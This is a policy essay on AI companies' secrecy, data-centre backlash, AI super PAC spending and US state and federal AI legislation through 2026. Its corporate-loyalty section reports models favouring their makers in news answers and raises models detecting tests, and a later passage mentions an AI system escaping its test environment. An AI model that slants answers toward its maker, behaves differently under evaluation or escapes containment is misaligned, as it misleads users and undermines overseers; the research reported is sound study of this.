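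The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. These scores aren't fully comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit information themselves, which probably raised the scores, and the 2025 edition used new and often harder questions and included different companies.

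*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The secrecy about computing power is evidence against lawsuits as the main cause, because the number of processors a company used isn't grounds for a copyright suit. Competition would explain the secrecy about both training data and computing power.

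Before most of the lawsuits began, OpenAI gave competition as a reason for withholding details of its training data. Its GPT-3 paper of 2020 had listed the main sources of that data, but its GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave no details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that "training data is technology". The Authors Guild didn't sue until that September. But programmers and artists had already sued AI developers by March, and a company is unlikely to give fear of lawsuits as its reason, because that would suggest it had something to hide.

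Security can also justify some secrecy, because someone who knows which websites a company copies could plant text there to corrupt its next model. But this is a better reason for withholding an exact list of sources than for refusing to say whether the data included pirated books or the questions from a safety test.

Lawsuits have also forced companies to reveal facts they had kept private. The authors' lawyers say their case made Anthropic's use of pirate libraries public for the first time. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the dates and sizes of the downloads, names the co-founder who made several of them, and quotes Dario Amodei's wish to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. Anthropic had resisted disclosing more. It produced a spreadsheet of the data used to train various models, then took it back, and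 Judge Alsup counted the gaps in the record against the company.

But court disclosure is a poor substitute for openness. The public learned only in 2025 about downloads made in 2021 and 2022, and the settlement ended the case before a trial could reveal more. Courts also keep much of the evidence confidential. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. The lawyers were looking for their clients' books and couldn't share what they saw with researchers who might have checked it for dangerous biology or leaked test questions.

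Creators have also pressed for laws that require disclosure. The European Union now makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. xAI sued to block California's law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. In the 2025 index, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models scored above average, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

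Lawsuits have probably made some companies less willing to name their data sources, and Meta's messages are the best evidence of this. But companies would have kept most of this information private anyway for commercial reasons. A company could avoid part of the conflict by letting safety researchers search its data confidentially for test questions or pathogen research, without publishing a list of books. Its lawyers might still object, because a court could order the researchers to hand over their findings.

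## Lobbying, campaign money and public relations

Artists and authors won most of their concessions by suing or by withholding their work. People who object to a data centre near their homes often have neither option, but they can vote. In 2026 their complaints became a national election issue, and AI companies responded with campaign money, advertising and promises to neighbours.

### Opposition to data centres

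Gallup found in May 2026 that most Americans oppose a data centre in their area, and opponents are increasingly organised. According to Platformer, the number of opposition groups doubled to 833 across 49 states, and in the first quarter opponents delayed or blocked 75 projects worth $130 billion. In July New York paused data centre construction for a year. In August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for data centres.

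Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3. Most of the measures set limits but still allowed some building, according to Gioino (2026) in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*. Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus there. Grove City now requires a public vote on large projects. In Perry, 87% of voters wanted large developers seeking tax breaks to post financial guarantees and meet noise limits.

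Size limits like Sunbury's allow a modest server farm but not the huge campuses that companies want for their most powerful models. Developers may build those elsewhere, though.

### OpenAI's promises to its neighbours

Two days after the election, OpenAI published its National Community Compact in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The table compares the compact's main terms, as described in Gioino and Gil's *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (2026), with promises OpenAI made earlier in the year. Stargate is OpenAI's data-centre building programme.

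| Subject | November 2026 compact | Earlier promises |
|---|---|---|
| Power costs | Pay for electricity and grid infrastructure at campuses it owns and operates, and post financial guarantees in case a project fails | January: pay for the energy infrastructure that Stargate sites need |
| Water | Write a water plan for each community | January: use only a fraction of a community's water |
| Secrecy | Limit non-disclosure agreements with public officials, and say more about construction and noise | August: give Texas accurate and timely information on power, water and public incentives |
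| Local benefits | Invest in childcare, education, healthcare and transport | August: publish yearly reports on hiring and investment at an Ohio site |

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had worked on the compact for months and that the compact mostly put existing pledges in writing. The earlier promises support this, so the election can't have caused most of the compact, though it may have affected when OpenAI published it. Earlier opposition is a more likely cause. When OpenAI announced a $30 billion campus in Georgia in July, it made four commitments to local people, which TechRadar's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* describes as an attempt to quell opposition.

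Other companies made similar offers. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover its power costs and to replenish water, according to Ramesh. OpenAI followed within weeks, but many details of both plans were unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026). Anthropic has said it will cover increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause (Feedbagel's *OpenAI Commits to Funding Energy Infrastructure and Reducing Water Usage*). Local opponents were pressing for such commitments, and President Trump was also calling on technology companies to pay their share, according to Lissner's *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (2026).

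Some of these promises cost little. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* cites the mayor of Abilene, Texas, who says the site there will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. The promise on power is more expensive, but it covers only campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. Other companies, including SB Energy in Ohio and Related Digital in Michigan, are developing some of OpenAI's largest sites. The January promise may cover those sites.

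None of the reported terms deals with catastrophic risk. OpenAI didn't offer its neighbours stricter tests of its models, better protection against theft or a condition for pausing. The compact could even increase the risk slightly, because its purpose is to get permission to build more computing power.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed rules that would require data-centre developers to cover electricity costs and be more open with communities. A company that has already promised to do this loses little if the law requires it, and its competitors would have to pay too.

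### Who paid for the campaigns

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited money and spend it on advertising for or against candidates, provided it works independently of their campaigns. Two networks of super PACs with money from the AI industry opposed each other in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

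The super PAC network Leading the Future has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; and the firm's founders, according to federal filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). OpenAI isn't among these donors, so the network's views aren't necessarily company policy.

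Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the other network, and later raised its total to $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Public First Action has passed about $24 million to its super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers both gifts, the $24 million must have come from other donors. But a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its money for elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

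Meta spent separately, mainly on state politics. In 2025 it set up one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to state campaigns. Meta said the second committee would defend American technology companies and support parents' control over their children's use of apps and AI. It was therefore offering parents help with an everyday harm while working to elect industry-friendly lawmakers.

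### What the advertisements were about

The donors' main interest was AI policy, but NBC News found that the networks' first advertisements, for the Texas and North Carolina primaries, didn't mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many of the later ones didn't either.

Both networks supported candidates from both parties and varied their messages accordingly. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran advertisements that sounded supportive or critical of Trump, depending on the audience.

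Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid talking about AI, its real concern, because few voters wanted weaker rules for AI companies. Public First's silence on AI is more surprising, since voters generally favour stronger rules. It may have judged that talking about Trump would sway more votes. Candidates who won with this help got no mandate from voters on AI, although they might feel grateful to the donors.

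Candidates and their allies talked about the industry much more openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and cited estimates that the advertisements cost about $60 million. The group had found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats or their allies mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has an interest in a high count.

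The advertisements most often focused on the cost of living and political corruption, and linked both to large technology companies and data centres. Some warned of AI's dangers or talked about protecting children. Voters therefore heard about AI mainly as an everyday harm, even in a year when Amodei and other company heads were calling for a slowdown.

### Results in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count that Stan cites. The table shows figures for five races from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The two sources differ on how much AI money went into South Carolina.

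| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost the general election |
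| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

AI policy was most clearly at issue in the New York race. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Leading the Future defeated him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share the group's views. Its spending may still have deterred other legislators from sponsoring similar laws. Bores thought the spending had helped his cause, saying it "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

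Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". But the November results can't show that AI money hurt the candidates who received it, because Democrats took both houses of Congress and Republicans backed by either network lost close races. Graham might have lost even without the industry's help.

A high overall success rate wouldn't show that the money worked, either. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that super PACs can raise their success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. It backed the winner in 10 of 18 competitive races.

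Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Sledge's sources think the networks pulled back because they realised how unpopular AI had become. The networks might have spent most of their money on primaries anyway, because it has more effect where fewer people vote. But Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which supports the sources' explanation.

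Some of the money is hard to trace. A campaign-finance watchdog complained in May that Leading the Future's two main arms had sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations, and that this hid who made the advertisements (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)).

### Changing the image

OpenAI now calls its data centres "compute campuses". In *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them 'compute campuses'* (Sataua, 2026), a brand strategist says that a campus "implies a university, not a warehouse". The day after the election, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published an essay predicting that AI would be the top issue in the 2028 presidential election. He called for a modern New Deal to help people use AI, and argued against shielding them from it.

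Some of the industry's persuasion was less open. In April a lifestyle influencer told her 1.4 million followers that America needed to invest in its own AI. She labelled the video as an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. Build American AI, a group with ties to Leading the Future, had paid, according to *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*.

The large AI developers are also contributing to a $500 million programme for people whose jobs AI might affect, according to Platformer. It will test ways to help workers adapt, including wage insurance, which tops up the pay of someone who has to take a worse job. The programme could help workers far more than renaming a data centre would, but neither changes how companies test their models.

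### Do chatbots defend their makers?

People increasingly ask chatbots about the news, including news about the companies that make the chatbots. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models' answers favour the companies that made them. Finke and Casper chose 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and put them to 21 of those companies' models, using 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

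The researchers compared how a company's models treated its own scandals with how they treated other companies' scandals, allowing for the fact that some models are more lenient in general and some scandals are worse. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker completely and always condemned every other company.

xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were too close to zero to show any favouritism. In one of the most extreme answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for applicants to medical residencies, and advised the user not to boycott or blame the company.

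The experiment doesn't show whether a company deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation or did so by accident, for instance by training them on text that its own staff wrote. Finke and Casper also consider a third possibility, that a model developed the tendency by itself because protecting its maker served some other goal. They have no evidence that this happened, but it would matter for catastrophic risk because it would be a mild case of a model pursuing an aim nobody gave it.

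Public anger doesn't explain the pattern well. Meta has had plenty of bad press, and its models showed no favouritism. At each of the four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least biased. Companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested.

If users trust these answers, the bias could weaken backlash by making a scandal seem less serious to someone thinking of cancelling a subscription. But the measured effects are mostly small, and Finke and Casper didn't test whether the answers changed what anyone did.

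### Accepting rules or buying off complaints

Backlash may have made it too risky for AI companies to oppose all regulation. On election night Altman wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this should ultimately limit AI progress. Two days later OpenAI was asking for binding rules on data centres. A company that needs to avoid looking hostile to regulation might also accept outside testing or incident reporting.

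Companies may instead have learned to address the loudest complaints and keep fighting other rules. OpenAI made promises about electricity, water and secrecy, the issues local residents had complained about. In the same year, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against a sponsor of a law on catastrophic risk, and after the election it still wanted to override state laws. Reuters reported in October that Brockman was calling for AI safeguards while the network he funds opposed regulation.

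So far the second explanation fits the spending better. Altman's post didn't commit OpenAI to anything, and other company leaders had already called for a slowdown in September, before anyone voted. OpenAI's proposed rules cover a subject on which it had already conceded. But the industry was divided. Anthropic funded the other side, and it had supported stronger safeguards for years, so backlash over data centres can't explain its position.

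People who worry about catastrophe disagree about whether to ally with people who object to data centres. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement could end up with laws on data centres and child safety that leave out extinction risk. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that people worried about extinction will never match the industry's money and influence without such allies.

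Compacts like OpenAI's could break up the alliance McCoy wants. If a resident's only complaint is her electricity bill, she may lose interest in AI policy once the company pays it. But Platformer argues that much of the opposition to data centres comes from fear of losing jobs to AI. People with that fear would still have a reason to vote for stricter rules even if OpenAI paid for their electricity.

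## Legislation: do laws on everyday harms bring catastrophic-risk laws with them

Voters angry about AI can ask for stricter rules, but legislators decide what the rules cover. The US Congress began with an everyday harm. In April 2025 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. President Trump signed it on May 19. More than a year later, it was the only enacted law in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of selected AI bills from the law firm Steptoe.

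Similarly, nearly all states have outlawed sexual deepfakes, but the main laws that make large developers manage catastrophic risk come from only California, New York and Illinois. Laws on everyday harms therefore don't automatically lead to laws on catastrophic risk. They could still help such laws pass if the parents and performers who campaign against everyday harms also support rules on dangerous models.

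### Actors and California's vetoed safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against mass deaths and similar disasters, and to be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. More than 120 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to approve it.

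Performers who had organised over an everyday harm used their fame and contacts to back SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. The bill would have given them no new control over their voices or faces, so their support is good evidence that activism over everyday harms carried over to catastrophic-risk legislation.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, despite SAG-AFTRA's support for it. On September 17, he had signed two bills on digital replicas that the union wanted. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models and did not consider whether a model would be used in a risky setting. Signing the replica bills may have made it easier to disappoint the actors, but the industry's opposition is enough to explain the veto.

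### Two California laws in two weeks

A year later Newsom signed a law of each kind. SB 53, on catastrophic risk, became law on September 29, 2025, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, on October 13. SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine.

The signing dates are weaker evidence of a connection than they seem, because almost any two California laws from that year would have been signed within weeks of each other. The legislature finished its session in September, and the governor then had until mid-October to decide on hundreds of bills.

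The two laws also had different origins. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died after talking to a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for SB 243. SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write a milder bill. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but it has no shutdown requirement.

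On both companion chatbots and catastrophic risk, Newsom vetoed a strict bill and signed a mild one. The day he signed SB 243, the mild chatbot bill, he vetoed one that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the makers could rule out certain harms. This suggests that the outcomes depended more on what he and the industry would tolerate than on whether one cause was helping the other.

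Some campaigners worked on both everyday harms and catastrophic risk. Encode, a youth-led group, co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 and has also worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A group like this can use the contacts it made on one subject when it works on the other.

### The 99–1 vote

The best evidence for carry-over comes from a fight over preemption, which is when a national law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz's version in the Senate bill tied the ban to federal broadband money.

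State officials of both parties objected, mainly because of everyday harms. Forty attorneys general signed a letter saying they wanted to keep laws on explicit AI images, deepfakes that mislead voters, software that sets rents, and spam calls. Musicians worried about losing the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law that protects a performer's voice from imitation.

Cruz then tried to win over these critics. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups thought this condition would let companies challenge the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Blackburn dropped the compromise within about a day and moved to strike the whole ban. The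 Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

The margin overstates the opposition. The ban was going to lose once Blackburn changed sides, and even Cruz voted to strike it. Still, the vote left California free to pass SB 53 less than three months later without risking broadband money. Parents, musicians and state officials had protected the states' power to regulate AI, which other people then used to address catastrophic risk.

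Catastrophic-risk laws survived almost by accident, partly because a compromise on everyday harms was badly drafted. If its exemption had been firmer, Blackburn might have kept to the deal, and states could have continued protecting children and singers while losing the power to regulate advanced models.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to add it to the annual defence bill. In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concludes that Congress won't accept preemption that replaces state laws with little or no regulation.

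### What the December 2025 order exempts

Trump responded with an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes these instructions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
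- The commerce secretary must list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws can lose some broadband money.
- Other agencies must consider withholding grants from those states.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that preempts state AI laws.

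The order exempts state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. But the exemption applies only to the law that the advisers draft. Stanford Law School's CIS (2025) points out that it doesn't, on its face, limit the lawsuits or the list of targets. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* warns that a state could therefore be sued or lose hundreds of millions of dollars over a child-safety law.

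David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said of children's safety, "We're not pushing back on that", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. Nobody made a similar promise about laws on catastrophic risk. Trump's order says that a national framework should protect children, respect copyright, safeguard communities and prevent censorship, a list that at least briefly covers the concerns of everyone who had fought the moratorium. It doesn't mention catastrophe. SB 53, which consists largely of reporting and disclosure duties, is the kind of law that a federal disclosure standard would replace.

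So far the order hasn't stopped these laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a catastrophic-risk law later the same month, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

### What the 2026 proposals would spare

In March 2026 the White House published its advice to Congress on AI legislation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), its main themes were what Sacks called the "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Three of the five concern everyday harms that had caused a backlash, but catastrophe is again not on the list.

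The framework asks Congress to override state laws on "AI development", which the White House considers an interstate matter with national security consequences, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. States would keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection, fraud and zoning, their rules for their own use of AI, and laws that apply to everyone, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

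Dividing development from use is less neutral than it sounds, because the division falls close to the line between catastrophic risk and everyday harm. A state that wants chatbots to stop flirting with children can regulate how companies offer them, but it has to regulate development if it wants a developer to test for bioweapons risk or to protect a model from theft before release.

The table compares the main proposals.

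| Proposal | State laws it would spare | State laws it would override | National rules on catastrophic risk | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, mid-2025 | In the last compromise, some child-safety and likeness laws | Most other AI laws | None | Struck out, 99–1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Child safety, consumer protection, fraud, zoning, general laws | Laws on AI development | Not a main theme | Advice to Congress |
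| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on how people use AI | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Published safety plans | Draft; its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| Blackburn's deal with the White House, June 2026 | Not settled | "Some" AI laws | None reported | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General laws | New state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | No known vote |
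| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not reported | State AI laws | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | No known vote |

Blackburn's deal came closest to an open trade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that the White House was offering to support her Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, and age verification in exchange for Congress preempting some state AI laws. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a conservative leader who called it the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the "populist AI revolt". Under the deal, anger about children and deepfakes would have led to rules on those harms, but states would have lost some of their power to regulate AI.

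The deal would not necessarily have overridden SB 53. Blackburn's office called it "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the deal on free-speech grounds. The term normally means that a federal law overrides state laws only on the subjects it covers. If the package covered only children, creators and communities, it would have replaced state laws on those subjects and left catastrophic-risk laws in place. But factions in the White House disagreed about what they wanted, and some may have wanted much broader preemption.

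The deal stalled within weeks. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) gives several reasons: the House and Senate disagreed on key provisions, the White House was divided over how broad the preemption should be, and child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws at all. For the second time, these groups were reluctant to accept a bargain that offered them much of what they wanted. They were probably protecting their own state laws, but their reluctance again helped protect the catastrophic-risk laws too.

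### From no rules to some rules

In 2025 supporters of preemption offered nothing on catastrophic risk in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a substitute, the draft Great American AI Act, which would have made developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish plans for managing their models' most severe risks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* shows that the draft defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as SB 53. A safety group still objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

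On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. It provides for independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The government could issue emergency orders restricting a model if catastrophe were imminent. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

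The bill's preemption is narrow, but it focuses on catastrophic risk. States couldn't impose new duties on developers for openness about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, according to the policy-tracking site PRIA. Crowding out would produce this pattern, in which everyday-harm laws survive and states lose power over advanced models. However, the bill would replace that state power with national audits and emergency powers that no state has matched. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, who had concerns about the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its auditing rules and narrower preemption.

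In September the Senate's negotiators went further, with a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care to the public and let the government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This draft, too, would override state AI laws.

Public anger over everyday harms probably contributed to this change. It helped defeat preemption twice when supporters offered nothing in return, which gave them a reason to offer something. Those defeats also left states free to pass catastrophic-risk laws, which made the industry more eager for a single national standard. Axios reported in June that stronger state laws were pressuring the White House to act.

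More capable models could have produced the same change even without parents' anger. Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The escape happened after the June draft was public, so it can't explain that draft, but it may have contributed to the bills that followed.

None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House sent the bill to committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before new members take their seats in January will expire.

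### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Concern about catastrophe drove this law, but one of its sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes, had already worked on everyday harms, sponsoring a 2024 law that restricts addictive social media feeds for children. New York had also passed rules for companion chatbots earlier in 2025. A legislator who has already beaten technology companies over children's feeds may be more willing to confront them over weapons risks, although one senator's career is weak evidence.

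Illinois went further than New York in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a law on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones, so catastrophic risk was again the main motive. A year earlier, Illinois had banned AI systems from providing therapy.

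All three states with catastrophic-risk laws had also acted on chatbots and mental health. This could mean that laws on everyday harms help bring about catastrophic-risk laws, or just that some legislatures regulate technology more than others. Utah and Texas have passed laws on everyday AI harms but nothing comparable on catastrophic risk.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. Its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots was about children, but in 2026 it began asking broader questions. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had demanded documents from the two companies on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify and sent similar demands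 to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

Concerns about both everyday harms and catastrophic risks seem to have driven this investigation. Privacy is an everyday concern, while "safety incidents" could include a model breaking into other companies' computers. The FTC can ask about both without a new law. If a company tells customers that its model is safe and hides evidence that it isn't, that may be deception, whether the model endangers a lonely teenager or a power grid.

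Consumer law is a promising way to extend oversight from everyday harms to catastrophic risks, because an agency built to deal with everyday harms can demand documents about much larger ones. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. But the FTC can act only on unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that openly admits to taking a large risk may not be deceiving anyone.

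The agency could also be used to weaken state laws. The December 2025 order required the agency to explain when federal rules against deception override state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls, but the promises are voluntary. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will continue to let the companies regulate themselves.

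In early December the White House gave the six signatories until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

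Catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks, was the main motive. The accord covers protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, which had become a practical problem after the escape in July. In June, Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that provided for voluntary testing of advanced models before release.

Everyday harms played little visible part in the voluntary safety pact between Trump and AI CEOs. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump supported the rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections, and promised that the companies would be good for their neighbours. He accepted stronger promises from the companies on catastrophe but refused what many protesters wanted most.

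Public hostility may still have mattered indirectly. The accord was signed five weeks before elections, when AI was unpopular with voters, and a ceremony with the heads of six companies let the president look as if he had the industry under control. Wanting to look in control would also explain why the accord has no penalties. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in much the same way, and its members didn't cut their pollution faster than other firms. Outside auditors could make the accord stronger than Responsible Care, depending on what they are allowed to see and publish.

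### Should safety advocates join the backlash?

People who worry about AI catastrophe have to decide whether to ally with people who are angry about AI for other reasons. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against trying to build a mass movement. He thinks the risk of extinction alone won't attract enough people, so organisers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those causes are more popular and could take over the movement.

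He also thinks that safety is a poor subject for a movement because the right demands keep changing. Campaigners who had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed amount of computing power, would now be defending demands that no longer make sense. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe in that way. Politicians could satisfy such a movement with rules that sound strict but do little to reduce the risk.

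Leicht also worries about credibility. Legislators take public anger seriously when they believe it is spontaneous. If they learn that safety funders organised some of it, they may dismiss the genuine anger too, and protesters' worst behaviour would damage the credibility of the experts legislators now listen to.

Alex McCoy of Humans First replies in Transformer that Congress will regulate AI anyway, and that whoever turns up with organised voters will shape the law. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he says, "its concerns will be left out". Gains from quiet work with officials have also proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act.

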